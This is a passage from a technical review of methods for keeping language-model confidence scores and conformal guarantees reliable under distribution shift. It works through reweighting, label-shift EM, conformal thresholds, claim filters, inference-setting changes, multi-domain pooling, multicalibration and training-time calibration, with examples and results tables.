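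The weights can be nearly equal even when the separation is this clear. If every calibration question looks about equally unlike the target, each gets about the same small weight, and rescaling turns these into values near 1. For example, outputs between 0.28 and 0.32 for all calibration questions would become weights between roughly 0.9 and 1.1. This is the same as in the example without rare entities, where the effective sample size was perfect and the correction was useless.

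Missing overlap is enough to explain the natural-pair result, so the result does not show that the chance of a correct answer to a given question had changed. Afrin and Shihab make no claim about other representations, such as embeddings, and they did not try other caps. On the second model's answers, weighting improved the raw Brier score by 0.067, compared with 0.058 for plain Platt scaling, but the intervals overlapped heavily.

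Moving from one benchmark to another is also a severe test of how weighting would perform in deployment. If a service's users gradually asked more about rare entities, their questions would probably still overlap with the calibration data, and weighting would have a better chance of working. These tests provide no evidence on how much it would help.

### Correcting for label shift

Label shift calls for a different correction. When the share of correct answers changes from π_cal to π_dep, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of every calibrated probability by the same factor:

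new odds = old odds × [π_dep / (1 − π_dep)] / [π_cal / (1 − π_cal)].

Suppose half the answers are correct in the calibration set and 80 per cent are correct in deployment. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 4, so the odds for each confidence score are multiplied by 4. A confidence of 0.60, or odds of 1.5, becomes odds of 6, or a confidence of 0.86.

Without deployment grades, π_dep is unknown. Afrin and Shihab estimated it with expectation-maximisation (EM), which averages the current probabilities to estimate π_dep, uses that estimate to adjust the probabilities, and repeats until the estimate settles.

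The previous section's example of two conflicting accuracy estimates shows what can go wrong. The calibrator assigns a 0.8 probability of being correct to answers about common entities and 0.2 to answers about rare ones. Half the calibration answers are correct, and 68 per cent of deployment questions are about common entities. The average predicted probability on the deployment questions is initially 0.61. Adjusting the probabilities once raises the average to 0.68, and repeating the adjustment eventually raises it to 0.80, with final probabilities of 0.94 for common entities and 0.50 for rare ones.

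Those final probabilities are correct under label shift, but under covariate shift the calibrator's original outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 were already correct. In that case, EM's adjustment raises the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20.

In Afrin and Shihab's label-shift control, EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, about a third of the improvement possible with the true label shares. On natural pairs, EM was the only method that did worse on average than the raw scores. It raised the Brier score by an average of 0.023 and did harm in 49 per cent of transfers. On the second model's answers, it raised the score by an average of 0.043 and did harm in 59 per cent of transfers. The intervals for both average changes include zero, but plain Platt scaling, which EM started from, improved on the raw scores in both cases.

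Afrin and Shihab conclude that the natural shifts are not label shifts. That is likely, given how different the questions are, though small samples may also have contributed. EM used only 16 target scores, and its starting probabilities were often inaccurate because they came from calibrators fitted on 24 answers.

### Matching accuracy at each score instead

Dong and colleagues avoid density ratios altogether. Their expectation consistency condition requires only that inputs with the same score have the same average accuracy in the source and the target, so they train a classifier to meet it. The method needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

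1. Add a second output to the network and train it on source labels to estimate h(x), the chance that the classifier's prediction for x is correct.
2. Sort source and target inputs into bins by the classifier's confidence.
3. In each bin, compare the average of h(x) over source inputs with its average over target inputs.
4. Average these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of target inputs, and add the result to the usual training loss.

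In symbols, the added term is

L = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |mean of h(x) over source inputs in b − mean of h(x) over target inputs in b|,

where n_b is the number of target inputs in bin b and N the total. In the 80/20 example, h would be 0.9 for common entities and 0.4 for rare ones. The two averages at a score of 0.8 would be 0.80 and 0.55, so the loss would be 0.25. Training could reduce it by giving rare entities lower scores, which would move them into bins with other difficult questions. A loss of zero means that the target is as well calibrated as the source, so the classifier still has to be calibrated on the source.

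Networks train on small batches, so each bin holds few inputs. Noise then creates gaps between the measured averages even where the true averages are equal, and because the loss uses absolute values, these gaps don't cancel out. Dong and colleagues therefore keep running estimates of each bin's averages across batches. They also replace the sharp bin edges with gradual ones, so that a small change in confidence has a small effect on the loss.

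They compared the method with TransCal and with two others. DRL trains the classifier to cope with unfavourable shifts, and PseudoCal blends target images into artificial examples for calibration. The last column shows what target labels would achieve. These are some of the ECE results:

| Target and network | Uncalibrated | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | Consistency loss | Target labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
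| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| USPS digits, ResNet20 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Photographs, Wide-ResNet50 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sketches of 1,000 classes, ViT-L | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The consistency loss was best or close to best in most settings, and its advantage over TransCal was largest where the images differed most. But its ECE on house numbers was 0.22, which is still too high for most uses. The method also changes the classifier, and accuracy changed by −1.5 to +2.1 percentage points.

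The method still needs overlap between source and target inputs, even though it avoids weights. The second output learns from source labels, so it has to extrapolate for unfamiliar target inputs, and errors in those estimates can bring the loss to zero. The method also assumes that P(Y | X) stays fixed.

Dong and colleagues designed the loss for classifiers and tested it only on images and simulated data. For free-form answers, the second output would be a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct. In the tests described earlier, such probes often ranked answers poorly on new tasks. If a probe did give accurate estimates on deployment questions, a developer could use them as confidence scores without the extra loss.

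## Conformal thresholds and answer sets under shift

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about answers as a group, whereas a calibrator rates each answer. A developer uses graded calibration questions to set a threshold so that, for example, 90 per cent of the answer sets returned to users contain the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the model or its confidence scores are poor, but only if deployment questions resemble the calibration questions.

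### A threshold from nine graded questions

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model. It needs a nonconformity score, which is higher when a candidate answer fits the model's prediction less well. For multiple-choice questions, a common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives to an option. If α is the share of misses the developer will accept, the steps are:

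1. Compute the nonconformity score of the correct answer to each of the n graded questions.
2. Sort these scores and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every candidate with a score at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine graded questions give scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the target is 80 per cent. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. A new question asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the model gives George Eliot a probability of 0.45, Jane Austen 0.35, Charlotte Brontë 0.15 and Elizabeth Gaskell 0.05. Their nonconformity scores are 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95, so the answer set contains Eliot and Austen.

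The proof requires the ten questions to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The correct answer to the new question is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 8/10 chance of being among the lowest eight. If there are no ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

With a target of 95 per cent, the rank would be 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores. The method treats the missing tenth score as infinite and returns every candidate, so the set certainly contains the right answer but is useless for narrowing down the candidates.

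### A guaranteed rate is not a calibrated probability

The 80 per cent in the example is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, not the probability that George Eliot is correct or that this particular answer set contains the right author. A calibrated probability of 0.8 describes the answers that received 0.8, whereas a conformal guarantee applies to easy and hard questions together.

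Coverage can therefore differ widely between groups. Take the earlier mix of 80 per cent common and 20 per cent rare entities, and suppose that the sets contain the right answer for 95 per cent of common entities and 70 per cent of rare ones:

Calibration mix: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

Deployment mix: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775

The developer has met the 90 per cent target on the calibration distribution, but coverage in deployment is below 78 per cent because the mix of inputs has changed. The same change can also make a calibrator inaccurate.

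### Filtering the claims in a long answer

Because no one can list every possible answer to a request for a biography, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use a conformal threshold to remove doubtful claims from a single answer rather than to build a set of answers. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) describes their method before extending it. A language model splits each calibration answer into claims, a grader marks each claim true or false, and a scoring function gives each claim a confidence. For each answer, the method records the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims, which is the highest confidence given to any false claim. It then applies the conformal rule to these thresholds.

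Suppose the highest confidences given to a false claim in each of nine answers are 0, 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, where 0 means the answer has no false claims. For a target of 80 per cent, the threshold is again the eighth value, 0.70. If a new answer has claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, the filter keeps the first two. Under exchangeability, the filter's coverage, which is the share of filtered answers with no false claims, is at least 80 per cent. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false.

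Meeting the guarantee can require removing most of the claims. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to long answers to medical questions. The filter met a 90 per cent target but kept only 2 per cent of the claims, and at an 80 per cent target it kept only 6 per cent. A single high-scoring false claim determines each answer's number, so a scoring function that occasionally gives false claims high scores raises the threshold for every answer.

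The filter's coverage also depends on the mix of questions. On short biographies with an 80 per cent target, Noh and colleagues measured coverage of 74 per cent for people with little-viewed Wikipedia pages and 85 per cent for people with popular ones. The average over all the test biographies was 81 per cent, but coverage would probably be nearer 74 per cent in a service whose users asked mostly about little-known people.

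### Weights, and the weight at infinity

Density ratios can correct a conformal threshold much as they correct a calibrator. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a share of the total weight. For a new prompt x and calibration prompts x₁ to x_n, the shares are

share of calibration example i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)),

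share at infinity = w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)).

The threshold is the lowest score at which the examples scoring at or below it account for at least 1 − α of the total weight. The new prompt's own weight is placed at infinity, the worst case, because the score of its correct answer is unknown. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the threshold, since the number cancels.

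In the nine-question example, suppose the two questions with the highest scores, 0.70 and 0.90, are of a kind that is more common in deployment. They get a weight of 3 and the other seven get 1, for a total of 13. For a target of 80 per cent, the result depends on the weight of the new prompt:

| Weight of the new prompt | Share at infinity | Threshold | Answer set for *Middlemarch* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
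| 1 | 1/14 = 0.07 | 0.90 | Eliot, Austen, Brontë |
| 3 | 3/16 = 0.19 | 0.90 | Eliot, Austen, Brontë |
| 4 | 4/17 = 0.24 | Infinite | All four |

In the last row, the calibration examples have only 76 per cent of the weight, so no finite threshold can reach 80 per cent. The answer set includes every answer whenever the share of weight at infinity exceeds α. With a 90 per cent target, this happens when the new prompt weighs more than a ninth of all the calibration examples together. For 24 calibration answers with an average weight of 1, as in Afrin and Shihab's tests, a new prompt with a weight of 2.7 is enough. A very confident domain classifier can give the new prompt a weight of 99, and the threshold is then finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 891. In a claim filter, an infinite threshold removes every claim.

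The method restores the full guarantee under covariate shift with overlap if it uses the true density ratios. Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They predicted the noise level with a linear regression, set a 90 per cent target, and created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals averaged 90.2 per cent coverage without the shift and 82.2 per cent with it. Using the true weights raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8 per cent, but coverage varied more from split to split because weighting reduces the effective sample size. This is a far easier case than text because the data have five input variables and the form of the shift is known.

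### DS-CP: a fixed weight in place of the prompt's own

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt the weighted method to prompts. Their version, DS-CP, needs graded calibration questions and a batch of ungraded prompts from the target:

1. Turn every prompt into an embedding. They used a small sentence model that outputs 384 numbers.
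2. Train a domain classifier to tell source embeddings from target embeddings, and convert its output into a density ratio for each calibration prompt.
3. Replace the new prompt's weight with a fixed number λ, by default the largest weight of any calibration prompt.
4. Compute the nonconformity score of the correct answer to each calibration question.
5. Find the weighted threshold, with the weight λ at infinity.
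6. For every prompt in the batch, return all the candidates at or below this one threshold.

The third step prevents an unusual prompt from forcing the set to include everything. In the nine-question example, λ would be 3 and the threshold would be 0.90 for every new prompt, including the one with a weight of 4. The step raises small weights as well as capping large ones, so a prompt with a weight of 1 is also treated as if it had a weight of 3.

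Uneven calibration weights can still make the threshold infinite. Lin and colleagues prove that the share of the weight at infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. With a 90 per cent target, DS-CP therefore returns every candidate if n_eff is below 9 and never if it is 81 or more.

Fixing λ in this way causes a problem when inputs are very different from the calibration data. Suppose all the calibration prompts have the same tiny weight. Tibshirani and colleagues' method would give the new prompt a relatively huge weight and return everything, which at least shows that the calibration data are uninformative. In DS-CP, λ is equally tiny, so the common factor cancels and leaves the ordinary unweighted threshold. With the default λ, DS-CP becomes more conservative when the calibration weights are uneven, not when they are uniformly low,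 as Lin and colleagues write.

Their coverage guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Write π_i for the share of weight on calibration example i, S for the list of all the scores including the new one, and Sⁱ for the same list with the i-th score and the new one swapped. If λ is at least as large as every calibration weight, then

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i E[π_i · TV(Sⁱ, S | weights)].

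TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Coverage is at least the target minus a penalty. The penalty is a weighted average of the TV distances between the joint distribution of the scores before and after the new question is swapped with each calibration question. If the questions are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution and the penalty is zero. If the penalty is 0.15, a 90 per cent target guarantees only 75 per cent coverage.

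A developer can't compute the penalty, because it depends on the scores of correct answers in deployment. Lin and colleagues show that it is small if prompts with nearby embeddings have similar score distributions and most of the weight falls on calibration prompts near the new one. The first condition is plausible for some subjects, but an embedding made to capture meaning may place easy and hard questions on the same topic close together.

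### Better coverage on 272 pairs of subjects

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a version of MMLU with six options per multiple-choice question. For each of 16 open models, they set the threshold on one of 17 subjects and applied it to another, which gives 272 ordered pairs. The target coverage was 90 per cent. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. DS-CP raised the median coverage for every model and reduced the number of severe shortfalls, but its answer sets were somewhat larger.

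Enlarging an answer set can't lower its coverage, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the weights corrected the right pairs. Lin and colleagues therefore compared coverage pair by pair. The pairs with the worst coverage under the ordinary method gained the most, and those already on target changed little. This supports their view that the method adapts to the shift. But pairs with low coverage also have the most room to improve, and the main comparison was with ordinary conformal prediction. Comparing DS-CP with an unweighted method that returned equally large sets would isolate the effect of the weights.

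When Lin and colleagues multiplied the default λ by a number below 1, coverage could fall short on strongly shifted pairs. Multiplying it by 2 or 5 made the sets grow quickly but added little coverage. The results were similar with three embedding models and three kinds of domain classifier.

The experiments used a change of school subject as a stand-in for deployment, and every question had a fixed list of options. Lin and colleagues say that open-ended generation will need new score functions and new ways to evaluate the sets. The right answer is always among the candidates when a question has six fixed options, but free-text candidates are usually a sample of the model's answers. If none of the sampled answers is correct, no threshold can produce a set that contains a correct answer.

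### A guarantee for shifts named in advance

For claim filters, Cherian and colleagues take a route that needs neither density ratios nor deployment prompts. They let the threshold vary with features of the prompt and answer, such as the topic. The developer chooses a class F of functions of these features, and the method fits the threshold by quantile regression. At a 90 per cent target, this regression penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. With a small random adjustment to make the rate exact, the result satisfies

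E[f(X) · (Z − (1 − α))] = 0, for every f in F,

where X stands for the features and Z is 1 if no false claim remains and 0 otherwise.

Each non-negative f in F can describe a shift in which the deployment distribution is the calibration distribution reweighted by f. Dividing the equation by the average of f gives P_dep(Z = 1) = 1 − α. The filter therefore keeps its target rate under every shift in the class, even if the developer doesn't know which one will occur.

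The simplest class F contains an indicator for each group. With one group for common entities and one for rare ones, the filter has 90 per cent coverage in each. Moving from an 80/20 mix to a 30/70 mix then leaves overall coverage at 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.90, compared with 0.775 for the single threshold. The guarantee fails if the shift happens within a group, for instance if users start to ask about the most obscure of the rare entities. It also requires that the chance of a claim being true stays the same for a given prompt and answer. Adding many groups as a precaution slows the computation and can reduce the number of claims the filter keeps.

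Cherian and colleagues tested the group guarantee on short biographies of 8,516 people, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used page views as the feature and allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the available scores were too weak to guarantee zero false claims and still give useful output. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, error rates varied with a person's popularity. The varying threshold held them close to the target by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The experiment checked whether error rates stay near the target across levels of popularity, which is the property that protects against a change in the mix of people. It did not test such a change, because the calibration and test biographies came from the same pool.

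A second method from the same work comes closer to calibration. It lowers the guaranteed probability that an answer has no false claims when a high guarantee would remove too much text, and it reports the probability used. In one example, a 90 per cent guarantee removed nearly all of an answer about shingles vaccination, while a 63 per cent guarantee, with an improved claim score, kept nearly all of it. On medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, and within each narrow band they closely matched the share of answers without false claims. The filter kept at least 70 per cent of the claims in most answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the claims against reference answers, so each reported probability is the probability that all the claims left in an answer pass that grader.

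### Density ratios on medical answers

Noh and colleagues tested MACI, a conformal filter for free text, under a deliberate shift. MACI ranks an answer's claims by their estimated probability of being true, then keeps claims from the top of the ranking as long as the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. If four claims have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.34, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps the first two. Three language models supply the probabilities, and each group of answers has its own threshold. Without a shift, MACI met a 90 per cent target on medical answers and kept 50 per cent of the claims, while Cherian and colleagues' filter, at a fixed rate, kept 31 per cent.

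To create the shift, Noh and colleagues scored each medical answer by its agreement with other sampled answers. They put more of the easy questions in the calibration set and more of the hard ones in the test set. A variant called MACI-DRE estimated density ratios with a simple classifier, which took as input summaries of the agreement scores and the lengths of the prompt and answer. It then resampled the calibration set according to these ratios and ran MACI as before. Noh and colleagues grouped the answers by features of the text that suggest a risk of false claims, such as length and words like "always". These are the results for a 90 per cent target:

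| Risk group | Coverage, MACI | Coverage, MACI-DRE | Claims kept, MACI | Claims kept, MACI-DRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Medium | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| High | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The ratios brought coverage close to or above the target in all three groups. The share of claims kept fell by more than a third in the low-risk group and by half in the medium-risk group, although Noh and colleagues describe it as comparable. Some of this loss was unnecessary, since coverage in both groups exceeded the target.

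Setting a stricter target sometimes worked as well as using the ratios. Plain MACI with a 95 per cent target had a coverage of 0.94 in the low-risk group and kept 34 per cent of the claims, almost the same as MACI-DRE with a 90 per cent target. In the medium-risk group, plain MACI reached only 0.87, while MACI-DRE had higher coverage but removed more claims. With an 80 per cent target, MACI-DRE fell short in two groups, with coverage of 0.76 for low risk and 0.75 for high risk.

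The test also favoured density ratios because the shift followed an agreement score, and the classifier's inputs included summaries of such scores. In deployment, a developer would not know which feature had shifted. The classifier separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.94, so they overlapped more than Afrin and Shihab's benchmark pairs did.

### A limit on errors, moved between benchmarks

A developer may prefer to limit the error rate among the answers a system accepts. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, do this for language-model judges that choose the better of two responses. They ask the judge twice, with the responses in both orders, and average its preferences. The closer the average is to an even split, the higher the uncertainty. SCOPE then looks for the most generous uncertainty threshold that satisfies

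Σ over accepted judgements (error − α) ≤ −1,

where error is 1 for a wrong judgement and 0 for a right one. With a limit of 10 per cent, each right judgement adds −0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9. A hundred accepted judgements with nine errors give a sum of 8.1 − 9.1 = −1, which just passes, while ten errors give 0 and fail. The −1 leaves room for one unseen judgement to be wrong, and this is what makes the limit hold on average for new exchangeable data.

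Badshah and colleagues set thresholds on one benchmark and applied them to another, using 2,000 comparisons from each. RewardBench was the easiest of the three for all four judges. The table gives error rates among accepted judgements, in per cent, for a limit of 10:

| Judge | RewardBench to MT-Bench | RewardBench to Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench to RewardBench | Chatbot Arena to RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
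| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 14.9 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.3 | 18.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.3 | 20.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.9 | 17.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Every judge exceeded the error limit when a threshold set on the easy benchmark was applied to a harder one. The worst case was the 32-billion-parameter judge, which exceeded the limit by a factor of two. It was right on 89 per cent of RewardBench comparisons, so a threshold could accept 98 per cent of them and stay within the limit. The same threshold also accepted 98 per cent of the judgements on Chatbot Arena, where the judge was right only 79 per cent of the time, so it gave almost no protection against the additional errors.

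In the other direction, the error rate stayed within the limit, but the system rejected many judgements unnecessarily. With a threshold from MT-Bench, it accepted 67 per cent of the same judge's RewardBench judgements instead of 98 per cent. When thresholds were transferred between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similarly difficult, error rates stayed between 7.9 and 12.2 per cent.

These are benchmark pairs rather than changes in a service's traffic, and the task is choosing between two responses. Badshah and colleagues advise resetting the threshold on the target distribution whenever possible. In their tests without a shift, the average error rate stayed within the limit with as few as 50 graded comparisons, although the system accepted more judgements with 200.

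### Same questions, different inference settings

A conformal threshold can also fail when neither the questions nor the trained model has changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, and the temperature applied to the model's token scores. An operator might change these settings to save memory or adjust a service. They tested all 12 combinations of three quantization levels and four temperatures with eight small models on four benchmarks with fixed answer options.

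A change in temperature alone can move a correct answer across the threshold. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.30 at a temperature of 1. Its nonconformity score is 0.70, just inside the threshold from the first example. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the odds from 3 to 7 to 9 to 49, which reduces the probability to 0.16 and raises the score to 0.84. The old threshold then excludes the correct answer, although the model still ranks the options in the same order.

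Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed deployment at 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, then set thresholds under each of the 12 configurations in turn. These are the average coverages over the eight models, with a target of 0.90:

| Benchmark | Same configuration | Other configurations, average | Other configurations, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
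| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On the fourth benchmark, choosing actions on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The effect also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, average coverage under other configurations ranged from 0.795 for one model to 0.946 for another, so a developer can't assume that a change that is harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

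Density ratios can't correct this failure because the prompts have not changed. Pooling calibration data from all 12 configurations didn't correct it either, because a pooled threshold suits the average configuration rather than the one in use. Average coverage with pooling was 0.686 on MMLU-Pro.

Setting a separate threshold for each configuration and then using the highest one restored the coverage target in nearly all cases, but it made the answer sets larger. For questions with fixed options, this takes no extra grading, because the correct options are the same in all 12 configurations. With free text, changing the temperature or quantizing the model can produce different answers, which someone has to grade before the developer can set a threshold for that configuration.

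## Calibrating over many domains, without labels, or with a few new labels

Reweighting and several of the conformal corrections need prompts from deployment. Developers don't have these prompts before launch, and once they do, they usually have no graded answers to them. Of the other methods, some need nothing from deployment, some need only logged prompts, and the most direct one needs a few graded answers.

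### Pooling several source domains

Without deployment data, a developer can still calibrate on several domains instead of one. Suppose answers with a score of 0.8 are right 90 per cent of the time on trivia, 70 per cent on maths and 50 per cent on medicine. A calibrator fitted only on trivia maps that score to 0.9, which is 0.4 too high if users ask medical questions. A calibrator fitted on equal numbers of such answers from all three domains maps it to 0.7, which is off by at most 0.2 in any of them.

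This gain has a limit. Treat the accuracy at a given score as a number that varies between domains with variance σ², and treat deployment as one more domain drawn from the same population. The expected squared error of the calibrator at that score is then:

One source domain: 2σ²

K pooled domains: σ² · (1 + 1/K)

Calibrating on seven domains gives an error of 1.14σ², 43 per cent less than calibrating on one. Adding more source domains cannot bring the error below σ², because that part comes from the deployment domain's difference from the average.

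Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test on language in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. Their model found answers in passages and had to decide which questions to answer when some came from an unfamiliar dataset. They trained a calibrator on the original dataset plus one other, then tested it on questions that included some from a third. With the calibrator, the model could answer 56 per cent of the questions at 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent when it used its own probabilities. This measures how well the calibrator chose which questions to answer, but doesn't show whether the probabilities were right.

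In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) pooled images from several domains to calibrate image classifiers. They clustered the images by their features and fitted a temperature to each cluster, rather than one to the whole pool. They could then give a new image the temperature of the cluster it most resembled.

Afrin and Shihab tried plain pooling on judges' scores for free-form answers. For each judge and target benchmark, they fitted one temperature on the other seven benchmarks. This lowered the Brier score by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.147 for a temperature fitted on a single benchmark. Pooling did harm in 17 per cent of transfers, compared with 13 per cent for a single benchmark, but there are only 64 combinations of judge and target, so the difference is two or three cases. Even after pooling, the average Brier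 score was no better than a constant confidence of 0.5 would give.

### Groups that track the mix behind a score

Pooling averages accuracy over all inputs that share a score, which hides differences between them. Group-wise calibration learns a separate accuracy for each group at each score, such as the 0.9 and 0.4 for common and rare entities, so the calibration holds when the groups' shares change. Even a sensible-looking grouping offers no protection if its groups have the same accuracy at a given score.

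In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) had Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning before answering, and calibrated its confidence within groups of questions on similar topics. Among 87 test answers about computer security with a calibrated confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, the average confidence was 76 per cent and the accuracy 75 per cent. In 34 of those answers, the reasoning presented more than one option as plausible, and only half of these hesitant answers were right, compared with 91 per cent of the other 53. If the share of hesitant answers rose from 39 to 80 per cent, accuracy would fall to 58 per cent without any change in topic or confidence.

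They therefore added groups based on the reasoning. A second language model reads each reasoning text and answers ten yes/no questions, such as whether the text expresses uncertainty or corrects an earlier claim. The groups overlap, so a multicalibration algorithm fits the corrections one at a time:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence.
2. For every combination of bin and group, square the gap between confidence and accuracy and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers.
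3. In the combination with the largest result, change the confidence to match the accuracy.
4. Repeat until every result is small.

Fedorova and colleagues moved the fitted calibrators between four benchmarks, two with multiple-choice questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two with short free-form answers (TriviaQA and PopQA). Averaging their Brier scores over the four benchmarks and the twelve transfers gives:

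| Calibrator | Same benchmark | Another benchmark | Transfers worse than the raw score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.317 | 0.317 | – |
| Accuracy of each bin, no groups | 0.169 | 0.304 | 5 of 12 |
| Topic groups | 0.147 | 0.290 | 3 of 12 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1 of 12 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.131 | 0.198 | 1 of 12 |

Topic groups helped on the benchmark they came from but added little elsewhere. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics found in one benchmark describe another's questions poorly, whereas the questions about the reasoning mean the same thing on every benchmark. Part of the gain came from new information the reasoning groups supplied about which answers were right, rather than from calibration in the narrow sense. The raw score lacked this information because it came from a separate prompt that did not include the reasoning.

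The groups were not enough to correct for the largest change in difficulty, from PopQA, where the model answered 21 per cent of questions correctly, to MMLU, where it answered 83 per cent. The calibrator fitted on PopQA with both kinds of group raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.269. Between the two free-form benchmarks, the same kind of calibrator lowered the score in both directions, from 0.382 to 0.169 on PopQA and from 0.294 to 0.212 on TriviaQA. These results all come from one answering model. In use, the method also needs the reasoning text and an extra model call for each answer.

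### Training confidence into the model or a companion

A developer who controls training can change the source of the confidence score instead of correcting the score afterwards. Three recent methods do this and were tested on free-form questions unlike the training data. The experiments differ in their models, test sets and measures of error, so the figures below can be compared only within each method's experiments.

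CALM, from Jin and colleagues, fine-tunes the answering model. It assumes that the model is overconfident, concentrating its probability on too few tokens, and therefore raises the entropy of the token probabilities:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of token c. CALM adds an adjustable scale and shift for every token to the training loss. An inner step fits the model to the training answers under the current scales and shifts, and an outer step changes them to raise the average entropy on held-out prompts. The inner step is there to stop the model from becoming uncertain by losing its ability to answer.

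Jin and colleagues trained four models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA. The average Sem-ECE, the calibration error of agreement among sampled answers, was 0.067 with CALM and 0.085 without any calibration. Mistral improved from 0.074 to 0.037 and Vicuna from 0.142 to 0.111, while the other two models hardly changed. A plain entropy penalty (0.102 on average) and another fine-tuning method (0.111 after tuning) both did worse than no calibration. The comparison did not include temperature scaling. CALM is a poor fit for questions with many right answers, because agreement on them is already too low and CALM's outer step only pushes towards more entropy.

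CALIBER trains the model to state its confidence twice. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that confidence before the reasoning can only reflect how hard the question is, while confidence after the answer can reflect that particular answer. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each maths problem several times and earns this reward for each attempt:

R = correct + valid format + [1 − (p_before − r)²] + [1 − (p_after − y)²],

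where r is the share of attempts at the problem that were right and y is 1 or 0 for this attempt. If six of eight attempts are right, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight, and the target afterwards is 1 for six of them and 0 for two. The squared terms reward honesty. If an answer has a chance q of being right, a stated confidence of exactly q earns the most on average.

The baselines were simpler reward schemes trained on the same problems. This table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer, next to the lowest ECE among the baselines:

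| Test questions | CALIBER, 7B | Best baseline, 7B | CALIBER, 30B | Best baseline, 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, as in training | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.119 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.374 |

CALIBER usually had the lowest error, but its error was still at least ten times larger on SimpleQA than on maths. The models answered only about 5 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly. Swapping the two targets increased the ECE on every dataset outside maths for both models, which supports the idea behind the method. Several baselines were simplified versions of published methods. Finlay and colleagues did not compare CALIBER with an ordinary calibrator fitted after training, so it is unclear how much of the gain a developer could get with that simpler method.

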